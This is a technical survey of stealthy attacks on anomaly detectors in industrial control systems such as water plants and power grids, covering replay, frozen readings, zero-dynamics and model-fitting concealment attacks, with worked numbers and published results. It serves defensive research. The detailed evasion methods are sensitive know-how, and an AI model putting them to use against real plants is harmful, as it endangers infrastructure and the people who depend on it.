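These limits assume an attacker who knows the plant model, the filter, the commands and the detector's settings, sees every genuine reading in real time, and can replace all of them. Murguia and Ruths present this as the worst case.

Against CUSUM, the attacker also needs the current value of S to size the initial push, and the plant never transmits that value. Murguia and Ruths count this as an inherent security advantage of CUSUM, but it seems a small one. An attacker who doesn't know S can skip the push and keep z at or below b from the start, which never raises S and eventually produces the same steady error.

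*Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) extends the worst-case attacks on both detectors from linear plants to nonlinear grid models. The attacker can spread the false data over whichever measurements are accessible, but must then adjust it to satisfy the grid's physical constraints, which the simpler attacks ignore.

A zero-alarm attack also stops the usual false alarms, and operators who normally get 29 a day might notice a day without any. Murguia and Ruths mention a second class of attacks, which avoid this by keeping the alarm rate close to normal. In the example, the attacker could generate ordinary random residuals and make them all negative. The scores would then have exactly their usual distribution, false alarms included, but the residual would average 0.80 standard deviations below zero and produce an average hidden error of 4.0. A detector that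 uses only z cannot distinguish this attack from normal operation at any threshold.

### Plants where the error has no limit

The hidden error in the example stops growing because F is less than 1, so old errors decay. In an unstable plant, whose state would grow without limit if it were not constantly controlled, old errors grow too. With F = 1.05 and the same residual of −2.58, the error passes 3,000 after 100 steps. For plants with several states, the corresponding condition is an eigenvalue of F with magnitude greater than 1. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also notes that a stealthy attack can destabilise the estimator while the residual stays within its permitted set.

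The water tank is a borderline case. Since F is 1, errors neither grow nor decay by themselves, and a constant residual adds the same amount to the error at every step. Only the rim of the tank limits the error, so its growth rate is what matters.

### Measuring damage instead of detection

Researchers usually compare detectors by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at many thresholds, using the same attacks throughout. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), point out that this comparison fails against an adaptive attacker. If the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker weakens the attack to stay below it, so the detection rate is 0% at every threshold.

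They propose two other measures. One is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause in some important quantity, such as acidity. The other is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by dividing the length of an attack-free recording by the number of false alarms in it. A good detector allows only a small undetected deviation for a given time between false alarms. They prefer this time to a false-alarm rate because stateful detectors don't make decisions at regular intervals, and because "one false alarm an hour" means more to an operator than a percentage.

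To find the largest deviation, they computed a greedy attack, which at each step reports the most harmful reading that raises no alarm. Against a stateless detector, which judges each residual on its own, the attacker can use the full threshold at every step. Their stateful detector was a form of CUSUM that sums the size of the residual rather than its square. Against this detector, the attacker can use the full threshold only once and must then keep the residual within the bias, as in the calculation above. In their survey of earlier work, the vast majority of detectors were stateless.

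**Acidity in a water treatment plant.** The first experiments were on SWaT, where water with a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. Both detectors had thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm probability. A crude forgery of the pH reading set off both, but when a compromised pump kept adding acid while reporting that it was off, only the stateful detector raised an alarm.

Urbina and colleagues launched ten stealthy attacks of about four minutes each against stateful detectors built on different plant models. With a linear model, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model this took more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. The comparison covers only settings that produce a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, which no control room would accept.

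**Water level.** In the same plant, the attacker reported a tank level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows when the real level reaches 1.1 m, so water spills if the reported level is more than 0.3 m too low. In 20 undetected attacks that averaged 40 minutes each, the stateless detector allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. The stateful detector prevented spills at a setting with 170 minutes between false alarms.

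At this rate, one detector on one tank raises about eight false alarms a day. The estimate rests on eight hours of attack-free data, which would contain about three false alarms. Since the error in a tank has no upper limit, a longer attack might do more damage.

Urbina and colleagues also recorded more than 200 GB of traffic at a large working water facility in the United States with over 100 controllers. They could not attack it, so they calculated what ten-minute attacks on the recorded signals could have achieved. The stateful detector again did better. Once its running total reached the threshold, a higher threshold gave the attacker no further advantage, as the theory predicts.

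They also found that many signals move together. A model that used one signal to help predict another closely correlated one left less room for hidden deviations, assuming the attacker had compromised only one of the two.

The last experiments simulated attacks on the equipment that holds a power grid's frequency at 60 Hz. Models that used the control commands allowed about a tenth as much deviation as models based only on past readings. The stateful detector did better except at thresholds so low that they produced a false alarm every two or three seconds.

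A proportional controller, which responds only to the current deviation, let the attacker hold the frequency away from 60 Hz. With a proportional-integral controller, which also responds to the accumulated deviation, the attacker eventually had to stop interfering to stay undetected, and the frequency returned to normal. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. The integral term did not provide this long-term protection against forged sensor readings.

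Attacks on actuators were harder to hide than attacks on sensors. An attacker who forges a sensor reading knows exactly what the detector will receive, but the effect of a forged command also depends on how much electricity customers use in the next moment. Urbina and colleagues gave their simulated attacker perfect knowledge of future demand, so a real attacker would probably have to be more cautious.

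### Memory that keeps the sign

The stateful detectors described so far remember how large the residuals have been, but not their direction. A more direct answer to a one-sided error is to average the residuals with their signs, so that noise cancels and a constant push does not. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, includes a detector of this kind, the multivariate exponentially weighted moving average. For one sensor with a residual variance of 1, it updates an average w by

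w(k+1) = β r(k) + (1 − β) w(k)

and raises an alarm when w² is too large. A β of 1 gives the ordinary chi-squared detector, and smaller values give a longer memory.

In the worked example with β = 0.1, the noise in w has a standard deviation of 0.23. A threshold that normal operation exceeds 1% of the time is then 0.59, and an attacker cannot hold the residual above this without raising an alarm. The hidden error falls to about 3.0, compared with 5.5 for CUSUM and 12.9 for the chi-squared detector. However, a single false reading now has to be off by 5.9 standard deviations to raise an alarm, instead of 2.58. Operators who also worry about short, large attacks would need a second detector, and the two would share one limit on false alarms.

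Fast sampling makes the loss of the sign more serious. According to *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026), a chi-squared detector that samples ever more often ends up measuring only the signal's quadratic variation (roughly, how jagged it is), which a smooth, deliberate shift does not change. A test based on the likelihood of the whole signal responds to the shift, but it needs a model of how the attack distorts the signal.

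### Tests for random residuals

Other detectors check whether the residuals still look random. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) applies two standard statistical tests to a sliding window of residuals. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the residuals by absolute size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones, which should be similar in normal operation. The serial independence test counts how often the sequence switches between rising and falling. Too many or too few switches suggest a pattern.

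A simulation of a small ground vehicle with a forged speed reading used windows of 100 residuals, and every test was tuned for 5% false alarms. During a one-sided attack, the Wilcoxon test raised an alarm on 99.8% of samples, while a simple threshold and a CUSUM detector stayed below 4%. The serial test missed that attack but raised an alarm on every sample during an attack with a repeating pattern, when the Wilcoxon test did so on only 3.8%. In an experiment with a real vehicle, both kinds of attack steered it into a forbidden area undetected by the threshold detector, though the alarm rate rose for the randomness test suited to each attack.

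Bonczek and colleagues also calculated what an attacker who knows about the tests could still do. The Wilcoxon test uses only the residuals' ranks by absolute size, so many tiny negative residuals can balance a few large positive ones. With a long window, the attacker can push the residual to the threshold in about 29% of samples and keep the rest close to zero with the opposite sign. In the worked example, this would reduce the average hidden error from 12.9 to about 3.8, which is slightly more than the signed average allows.

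Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, propose a lighter test that does not store a window. It records whether each score z falls above or below its normal median and adds up the results. In simulation it flagged a constant attack and an alternating one that left CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged. The test probably caught the constant attack because the attack's scores stayed at a tenth of the CUSUM threshold, well below the normal median.

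Bonczek and Bezzo acknowledge that an attacker can change the size of the false data while keeping this pattern random, so they pair the test with CUSUM. The two detectors together would still miss an attacker who makes every ordinary random residual negative, because both work from z.

These tests also assume that the residuals are random when nothing is wrong. That is true of a Kalman filter with a correct linear model, but an imperfect model of a real plant may leave patterns in the residuals even during normal operation. Both evaluations used a vehicle with a simple, well-known model, so they provide little evidence about false alarms in a treatment works or a refinery.

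### Intermittent and zero-residual attacks

An attacker can also evade a detector that accumulates evidence over time. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, analysed a version of CUSUM that keeps a running total comparing how likely each measurement is under an assumed attack and under normal operation. The total rises on average during the attack and falls otherwise, so the attacker can stop before an alarm, wait for the total to fall and start again. If the attack shifts the average of a Gaussian measurement, the total rises and falls equally fast, and the attacker can be active for just under half of the time. Alternatively, the attacker can continue without pausing if the shift is at most half the assumed size, because the total then does not rise on average.

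Kurt and colleagues add two detectors to deal with this. One raises an alarm on strong evidence from a single time step, to catch the bursts. The other sorts the latest 80 chi-squared scores into five ranges that should hold about equal numbers, and raises an alarm if the counts are too uneven. They tested the combination on a simulated power grid with 23 meters, allowing about 15,000 steps between false alarms. For forged values slightly smaller than the measurement noise, the average detection delay fell from 48 steps to 39. Against larger forgeries, the combination did slightly worse than the original detector because each extra test adds false alarms.

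Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou (2019), in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures*, showed that the attacker may not need to know the alarm threshold. Their attack, designed to make a SWaT tank overflow, kept the detector's residual at 0.7 times the size of the genuine one. This residual was not zero, despite the attack's name, but it was small enough that the bias cancelled it at every step, so the CUSUM total stayed at zero whatever the threshold was.

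The attacker had to maintain estimates of both the real water level and the level the detector expected. Ghaeini and colleagues argue that earlier work had neglected how hard the second estimate is to maintain. Any noise the attacker cannot predict makes that estimate diverge from the level the detector actually expects.

As a countermeasure, they trained a random forest on sensor values, commands and residuals, taken at single instants and summed over two minutes. It detected 99.6% of attacked samples with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. But the training data contained labelled examples of the same attack, and the test data came from random splits of the same three days. The attack clearly leaves some trace in these records, but the result doesn't show that a plant could detect it the first time it happened. In Kus and colleagues' experiments, detection rates for some attacks fell sharply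 when the training data did not include them.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

All these detectors look for a difference between the attacked residual and a normal one, and sometimes there is none. Suppose the attacker in the worked example replaces the residual with fresh random noise that has exactly the same distribution. No test on the residual can detect this, because the residual is statistically unchanged. The filter no longer receives any information about the plant, and the standard deviation of its error grows from 0.75 to about 1.8. In a stable plant, this makes control worse but does not push the process in any particular direction. To cause more serious damage, the attacker needs an unstable plant, control of the actuators, or false data that describes a different but plausible state.

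**False data that fits the model.** Some power-grid software estimates the state from a single snapshot of readings, y = Hx plus noise, where H plays the role of C. It picks the x̂ that fits best and checks the residual y − Hx̂. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, the best fit moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

The new residual is identical to the old one, however large the error c is. The readings are wrong but consistent with one another, like two gauges on the same tank that both show 10 cm too little. Kurt and colleagues note that detectors based on snapshots are ineffective against this attack, whereas those that follow the state over time do better. A sudden jump to a different state would violate the plant's equations even if all the sensor readings were consistent with that state.

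**Control of both sensors and actuators.** As Urbina and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can drive the plant into any state while reporting the readings that the genuine commands would have produced, so the residual contains only noise.

In practice the attacker's model of the plant is imperfect, and its errors show up in the residual. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) analyses how large these errors are in the residual and when noise hides them. For example, if the attacker's model captures 95% of an attack's effect, a disturbance of 10 standard deviations leaves only 0.5 standard deviations in the residual. A steady residual of that size is below the 0.59 that the signed average tolerated in the worked example.

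**Zero dynamics.** Zero-dynamics attacks, which manipulate only the actuators, are possible when the plant has an internal motion that commands can excite without changing the readings. Consider a plant with two quantities, of which only p has a sensor:

p(k+1) = 0.9 p(k) + q(k) + u(k)

q(k+1) = 0.5 q(k) − 0.7 u(k)

If the attacker always sets u = −q, the command cancels q's influence on p, and the sensor shows nothing unusual. But the second equation becomes q(k+1) = 1.2 q(k), so the hidden quantity grows by 20% at every step. Starting from an unnoticeable 0.001, it passes 9 after 50 steps. The plant is stable when left alone, so stability does not protect a plant against this attack.

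The growth factor (1.2 here) is called a zero of the plant. If all the zeros are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the attack's effect dies out by itself. If one is larger, the state diverges while the output stays the same, as explained in *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025). The paper gives a fighter aircraft's flight control as an example of a system with such zeros. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes these attacks as perfectly stealthy against detectors based on output residuals.

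The attacker needs an accurate model of the plant to cancel q's influence, and any error in that model shows up in the sensor readings. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) confirms that uncertainty about the plant weakens the traditional attack, but also describes robust versions whose effect on the output remains negligible.

A lower threshold or a longer memory does not help against a perfect zero-dynamics attack, and neither does a neural network that receives only the same readings and the controller's intended commands. In the example, a sensor on q would expose the attack immediately. If the defender cannot install one, they have to change how the plant operates. One proposal is to change how the actuators hold each command between samples. Adding a secret signal, known as a watermark, to the commands would not expose the attack, because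 in a linear plant the effects of the watermark and the attack add up, and the attack still contributes nothing to the readings.

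## Neural models of normal operation and falsified sensor data

The limits on hidden damage in the previous section came from equations that describe the plant. A neural network trained on recordings of normal operation can learn relations between sensors that nobody has written down, but it provides no formula for how much damage an attacker could hide, so researchers have to attack the trained detector and measure the results.

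### Training and scoring an autoencoder

An autoencoder takes the readings of all the sensors at one moment, passes them through a middle layer, and rebuilds the original readings from that layer's output. Training adjusts the network so that the rebuilt readings match the real ones as closely as possible on normal data. The middle layer usually holds fewer numbers than there are sensors, so it can't store every reading separately and the network has to use relations between the sensors.

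Suppose that a flow sensor and a pressure sensor move together, and that in suitable units the pressure is always twice the flow. The network then needs only one number to rebuild both readings. It reproduces a flow of 1 and a pressure of 2 exactly, and likewise 3 and 6. Now a pipe bursts, and the sensors report a flow of 3 and a pressure of 2. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the closest pair the network can produce is 1.4 and 2.8. The score is the squared error, averaged over the sensors:

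score = [(3 − 1.4)² + (2 − 2.8)²] / 2 = 1.6

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested a detector of this kind that two of them had designed. Its alarm threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training data. The detector averages its most recent scores so that one odd sample does not raise an alarm.

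Averaging errors over sensors can mask a large error on one of them. If a plant has 82 sensors and the network reconstructs 81 of them perfectly, the error on the last one can be about nine times (√82) as large as if all 82 had equal errors, for the same mean squared error.

Erba and colleagues used two water distribution datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulation with 43 sensors sampled every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a testbed, and they used 82 of its sensors, sampled every second. The detector flagged 60% of attacked samples in BATADAL and 68% in WADI, with a false-positive rate of about 1% in both. That rate means roughly one false alarm a day for BATADAL and about 860 falsely flagged seconds a day for WADI, though many of those seconds would belong to the same alarm.

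### Forecasting networks

A forecasting network predicts the next readings from recent ones and uses the prediction error as a residual, much like a physics-based detector. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) trained a forecasting LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information from one time step to the next, on SWaT data. Their detector adds up each sensor's positive and negative residuals separately over ten steps and raises an alarm if any total is too large. This keeps the sign of the errors, which squared scores lose, and prevents a large error on one sensor from being hidden by averaging over the others.

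Forecasting can also check the order of the readings, which an autoencoder that receives one moment at a time cannot. But the predictions depend on earlier readings, which an attacker may also have falsified.

With both designs, engineers treat data that resemble the training data as evidence that the plant is operating normally. An attacker who intercepts the data between the sensors and the detector can make them look normal while a tank overflows. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests a separate attack, corrupting the training data, on eleven detectors. In the studies below, the training data are clean, and the attacker changes only the data the detector receives after training.

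### Replay with full and partial control

A replay attack substitutes earlier, normal readings for live ones. The best-known case is an early version of Stuxnet, which *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values inside the controller and played them back in a loop during the attack, so the control-room screens and any automatic alarms received readings from normal operation. The plant's control program kept running on the same false inputs.

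A full replay hid attacks almost completely from the autoencoder. Erba and colleagues replaced every reading during each attack with readings from the same time of day some days earlier. The detection rate per sample fell from 60% to 0% on BATADAL and from 68% to 7% on WADI. The attacker needed no calculation and no knowledge of the detector. Each set of replayed readings came from the same moment of normal operation, so the relations between them were intact.

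When an attacker replays old values on only some of the sensors, the mix of old and current values can look more anomalous than the attack would without replay. In the burst-pipe example, suppose the attacker can replay only the flow reading, and yesterday's flow at this hour was 4. The detector receives a flow of 4 and a pressure of 2, and the score rises from 1.6 to 3.6. Similarly, on BATADAL, partial replay raised the average detection rate above its original 60% until the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 sensors.

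In experiments by Erba and colleagues, replay sometimes lowered the detection rate when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the readings, although they conclude that it always causes more alarms below that level. On WADI, replaying three or more readings could lower the rate. Even on BATADAL, replaying the sensors attached to a single PLC lowered it to 36%. The 95% figure came from replaying the sensors that a different attack had altered most often, which did not necessarily belong to the same part of the plant. Sensors on one PLC tend to measure neighbouring equipment, so replaying them together probably preserves more of the relations that the network has learned.

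### False readings that fit the model

The attacker in the burst-pipe example could do better by reporting a flow of 1. That flow agrees with the genuine pressure of 2, so the score drops to zero.

Erba and colleagues tested two ways of finding such values. Their white-box attacker has a copy of the detector and searches for values within each sensor's normal range that lower the score. Their black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses some kind of reconstruction-based detector. This attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and uses it to pull abnormal readings towards normal ones. The table gives the share of attacked samples that the detector still flagged:

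| Attacker's control | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All readings | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All readings | White-box | 14% | 7% |
| All readings | Black-box | 14% | 31% |
| One PLC's readings, can observe the rest | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| One PLC's readings, can observe the rest | White-box | 34% | 12% |
| One PLC's readings, can observe the rest | Black-box | 34% | 36% |
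| One PLC's readings, cannot observe the rest | Black-box | 39% | 45% |

The weakest attacker, in the last row, still cut the detection rate by about a third on both datasets. On WADI, the black-box attacker was slightly more effective when altering three well-chosen readings than when altering all 82.

This attacker also didn't need a long recording. Trained on only 5% of the normal BATADAL data, the black-box method reduced the detection rate to 22%, compared with 14% when trained on the full recording. For the same test on WADI, Erba and colleagues give two conflicting figures, 24% and 50%. The method also lowered the detection rates of an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which scans short stretches of data for patterns, even though the attacker had trained an ordinary autoencoder.

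Finally, they ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and manipulated the plant in five ways. The detector caught four of the five when the readings were unaltered, and none when either method altered them. It also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, or about seven a day. The trial confirmed that the calculations are fast enough, but they only simulated intercepting the readings and gave the attacker control of all of them.

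### Forgeries that a person would notice

A good replay might fool both an experienced operator and a detector. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, found that detectors also missed some much cruder forgeries that would not fool the operator. They compare the problem to old footage from a security camera, which the current weather or daylight would give away. Real sensor data should be consistent in three ways: the sensors should agree with one another at each moment, each reading should follow plausibly from earlier ones, and the readings should have their usual average and spread.

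Their later study, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022), tested six detectors that learn from data without a physical model. It used three forgeries, each to test a different kind of consistency. Replaying only some sensors breaks the agreement between them, replaying every sensor in shuffled order breaks the sequence, and freezing every reading at its last value removes the usual variation.

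Three of the six detectors are the neural networks already described. An autoregressive model predicts one sensor from its own past and passes the residuals to CUSUM. PASAD compares recent stretches of one sensor's readings with a cluster of normal stretches. SFIG searches normal data for rules that relate several sensors and raises an alarm when a rule fails. Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the detection rates per attacked sample on BATADAL:

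| Detector | What its design suggests it checks | No forgery | Some sensors replayed | Shuffled | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Order | 28% | Not applicable | 29% | 0% |
| PASAD | Order | 24% | Not applicable | 3% | 47% |
| SFIG | Agreement | 47% | About 1% with 4 of 43 sensors | 15% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | Agreement | 63% | Mostly still detected | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | Agreement and order | 63% | Mostly still detected | 37% | 0.3% |
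| CNN | Agreement and order | 70% | Mostly still detected | 0.4% | 0.3% |

An operator would soon notice that every reading in the plant had stopped changing. But a constant signal is the easiest kind for the autoregressive model to predict, so the residual shrinks to zero. Many of SFIG's rules apply only to events such as a sudden change in a reading, and frozen data contains no such events. The autoencoder receives a combination of readings that occurred just before the attack, and it reproduces them well however often they are repeated.

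PASAD measures distance from the centre of the normal cluster, and shuffled normal data stay close to that centre even though no plant could produce them in that order. Erba and Tippenhauer had expected PASAD to check the order of readings because it works on stretches of consecutive values. The CNN also received consecutive samples and missed almost all the shuffled data, so giving a network earlier readings does not guarantee that it will use their order. Training rewards small errors on normal data but does not penalise small errors on impossible data.

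Erba counts both SFIG and the LSTM as able to detect shuffled data. That is generous, since SFIG lost about two thirds of its detection rate and the LSTM about two fifths.

As a remedy, Erba combined two simple detectors into one that raises an alarm if either does. The first fits a linear model that predicts seven tank levels from 24 other sensors, and applies CUSUM to the residuals. The second checks whether any sensor varies less than it ever did in normal operation. Together they detected 61% of the original attacked samples, all the frozen and shuffled ones, and 96% of those altered by the black-box method, with false-positive rates of 1% to 3%. However, Erba designed this detector to catch these forgeries and did not test it against a white-box attacker. A full replay in the original order would also preserve all three kinds of consistency.

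Detectors that don't use neural networks are also vulnerable to tailored attacks, as *White-box concealment attacks against anomaly detectors for cyber-physical systems* demonstrates.

### How few sensors are enough

Zizzo and colleagues looked for the fewest readings an attacker would have to falsify to prevent every alarm from their LSTM detector. They counted SWaT's 36 attacks as 34 because two pairs ran back to back. When the detector monitored 12 continuous sensors, it caught 24 attacks, and the attacker could hide 23 of them by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors. When it also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker could hide 27 by falsifying an average of 3.74 signals. Replay needed an average of 10.26 signals and failed to hide six attacks.

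Falsifying a few sensors can be enough to hide an attack because the network uses each reading to predict several others. In one attack, an attempt to empty a tank, four sensors set off alarms. The attacker could avoid the alarms by falsifying just one tank level, which shifted the network's predictions for the other three sensors close enough to their genuine readings. Attacks that showed up on more sensors were harder to hide, requiring an average of 1.4 falsified sensors when fewer than six of the 12 continuous sensors reacted and 5.63 when six or more did.

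This attacker had the detector and a model of the plant that was accurate except for sensor noise. Zizzo and colleagues then retrained the detector and tried the same false readings on the new version. On continuous data, 18 of the 23 attacks that had evaded the original detector also evaded the retrained one, but with pumps and valves included, only 15 of 27 did. Partial knowledge helps an attacker a lot, although less when the detector monitors more kinds of signal.

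Newer detectors represent the relations between sensors explicitly. In a graph neural network, each sensor is a node linked to related sensors, and the network predicts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of that sensor and its neighbours. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, attacked two such detectors, GDN and its extension TopoGDN. Their attacker could change the readings of five sensors by up to a tenth of their range, but could not change those of the target sensor, whose status the detector had to determine.

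GDN's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.38 on SWaT and from 0.79 to 0.45 on WADI. TopoGDN did somewhat better, falling from 0.88 to 0.44 and from 0.90 to 0.56. Putting random values in five randomly chosen sensors was enough to lower GDN's score on SWaT to 0.57, but TopoGDN's only to 0.80. Protecting a critical sensor helps little if the detector checks its readings against those of unprotected neighbouring sensors.

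These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier detection rates. The attacker aimed to cause false alarms as well as suppress real ones, and F1 reflects both. The attacker also had to query the detector and observe its outputs to train a substitute. Erba and colleagues ruled this out for their black-box attacker because such queries could raise an alarm in a real plant.

Graph networks thus follow the older pattern, in which falsifying a few well-chosen readings removes much of a detector's performance. Transformers, which learn how much weight to give each part of their input, are harder to judge because comparable tests on falsified plant data seem to be missing. *ARTA* (2026) describes modern deep-learning detectors for time series as often highly sensitive to localised corruption of their input, so transformers may be vulnerable too. A transformer that uses its prediction or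 reconstruction error as the anomaly score also relies on the same assumption as an autoencoder.

### Limits on the attacker

Most of these experiments altered recorded data, which can give attackers powers they would not have on a live network. *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Murillo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier attacks for this problem. Several need to know future readings or change readings the plant has already stored. Zizzo and colleagues' attacker begins falsifying data before the physical attack starts, so it must predict how the plant will respond. Other attackers need to train on recordings of the plant under attack, and collecting these would itself set off alarms. Replay, frozen data and the black-box autoencoder have none of these requirements.

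Erba and colleagues then carried out 25 concealment attacks on a simulated town water supply with an emulated industrial network. Some had little effect. When an attack drained a tank by switching off its pumps, the black-box method lowered the per-sample detection rate only from 86% to 81%. When another attack overfilled a tank, the method lowered the rate from 25% to 11%.

The effect of replaying old sensor data depended on how the attacker did it. Replacing the values inside network messages worked as planned. Replaying whole messages for several signals at once caused software errors that made some readings freeze while others repeated old data as intended. In the overfilled-tank attack, this accidental mixture lowered the autoencoder's detection rate to 5%, while the correct replay raised it to 32%. A monitor on the network might still have noticed the software errors.

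Checking sensor data against network traffic therefore gives the attacker more to falsify. A similar combination improved results in *ProvICS*, though the attacker there did not know about it. Tests on IT networks suggest that traffic detectors have their own weaknesses. In *Are We There Yet?* (2025), adding two connections hid every attack event from a graph-based detector on one dataset, while in another case adding 50 was not enough. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that detection rates fall when an attacker adds harmless-looking traffic, although training on such traffic slows the fall. An attacker in a plant would have to deceive both kinds of detector at once and keep the two sets of false data consistent. The difficulty depends on the protocol and on which machines the attacker controls, so it is not a permanent limit.

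Computing time is also a weak limit on the attacker. On a laptop, the black-box method took about 5 milliseconds per WADI sample, and new samples arrived every second. The white-box search took 0.6 seconds on average and varied enough that it would sometimes have been late, but a faster computer could fix that. Even with a faster computer, an attacker cannot change a reading that has already reached the detector or predict the random noise in a sensor they do not control. These limits are permanent, though not always large. Noise accounted for all three of the attacks that Zizzo and colleagues' method failed to hide.

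The number of sensors an attacker can falsify depends on the plant's layout. If readings reach the control room through separate PLCs and networks, breaking into one of them gives only partial control, but if all readings pass through one server, an attacker there can replay them all. Authenticating each sensor's signal would prevent changes in transit, but Erba and colleagues point out that authentication adds cost and that an attacker could instead break into the machine that runs the detector.

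Sensors that the attacker cannot tamper with are a lasting obstacle only if the attacker cannot forge other readings that agree with theirs. In the burst-pipe example, the genuine pressure reading did not help, because the attacker could choose a false flow reading to match it. A genuine level reading from the tank that feeds the pipe would expose the forgery, because the tank would be losing three units of water for every one the flow sensor reported.

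## Normal operation that changes: product switches, wear and drift

Most of the SWaT experiments described so far trained and tested a detector on recordings from the same eleven days, but real plants run for decades. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on SWaT's 2015 data, set its alarm threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ran it on normal operation from 2017. The false-positive rate rose to about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour. A few sensors, including one water-quality analyser, caused alarms repeatedly.

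A change in normal operation after training, with no attack involved, is known as drift. Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments*, distinguish sudden, gradual and recurring drift. The common causes differ in their timing:

| Cause | Usual timing | Example in a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| New product or operating mode | Sudden, often recurring | The plant switches to a second water source with a different pH |
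| Seasonal load | Gradual and recurring | Customers use more water in summer, so the tank drains faster |
| Wear | Gradual | The pump delivers less water at the same speed |
| Recalibrated sensor | Sudden | The level sensor reports 2 cm more for the same real level |
| Changed control logic | Sudden | The controller starts the pump at 0.6 m instead of 0.5 m |

When a plant returns to an earlier way of operating, the old model becomes valid again, so engineers should store it rather than overwrite it. A worn pump will not recover by itself, so the model of its earlier behavior is of no use until somebody repairs the pump.

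### Changed inputs and changed relations

The choice of remedy depends less on timing than on what has changed. Suppose that a detector predicts the next reading, y, from earlier readings and commands, x. Raeiszadeh and colleagues write the probability of seeing both at time t as

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(y | x)

The first factor describes how often each input occurs, and the second describes which reading follows from it. If only the first changes, the plant is running under different conditions but responds to each input as before. Statisticians call this covariate drift. If the second changes, the same inputs produce different readings. Koistinen and colleagues use "concept drift" only for this second case, whereas Raeiszadeh and colleagues use it for both.

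In the pipe example from the previous section, the pressure was always twice the flow. Suppose the training data covered flows from 1 to 3, and summer demand then produces a flow of 5 and a pressure of 10. The pressure is still twice the flow, so the simple autoencoder in that example would reproduce the pair exactly, but a rule based on each sensor's usual range would raise an alarm.

Now suppose that mineral scale narrows the pipe and the pressure rises to 2.4 times the flow. A flow of 2 and a pressure of 4.8 are both within their usual ranges, but the closest pair the network can produce is 2.32 and 4.64. The score rises from zero to 0.064 and stays above zero until somebody cleans the pipe or retrains the network.

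In practice, neural networks often reproduce unfamiliar conditions badly even when the underlying relation still holds, so covariate drift can also cause false alarms.

### One boundary around two products

A fixed model can fail in two opposite ways. For example, a reactor might make product A at 100 °C and product B at 140 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C for each. A detector raises an alarm when the temperature is more than three standard deviations from the average in its training data.

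If engineers train the detector only on product A, it accepts temperatures from 94 to 106 °C, and almost every sample of product B causes a false alarm. Training on equal amounts of data from both products stops these alarms. The average becomes 120 °C, and the standard deviation becomes √(20² + 2²), or about 20 °C, mostly because of the gap between the products. The detector now accepts anything from about 60 to 180 °C. While the plant is making product A, the temperature could rise by about 80 °C without an alarm, compared with 6 °C before.

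A more flexible model could learn two narrow ranges instead of one wide one. It would notice a reactor at 120 °C, which is wrong for both products, but not a reactor at 140 °C during production of A. Detecting that requires information about which product the plant is supposed to be making:

| Detector | Correct production of B | 120 °C while making A | 140 °C while making A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A only | False alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
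| One wide range for both | No alarm | Missed | Missed |
| Two narrow ranges, product unknown | No alarm | Alarm | Missed |
| Two narrow ranges, product known | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

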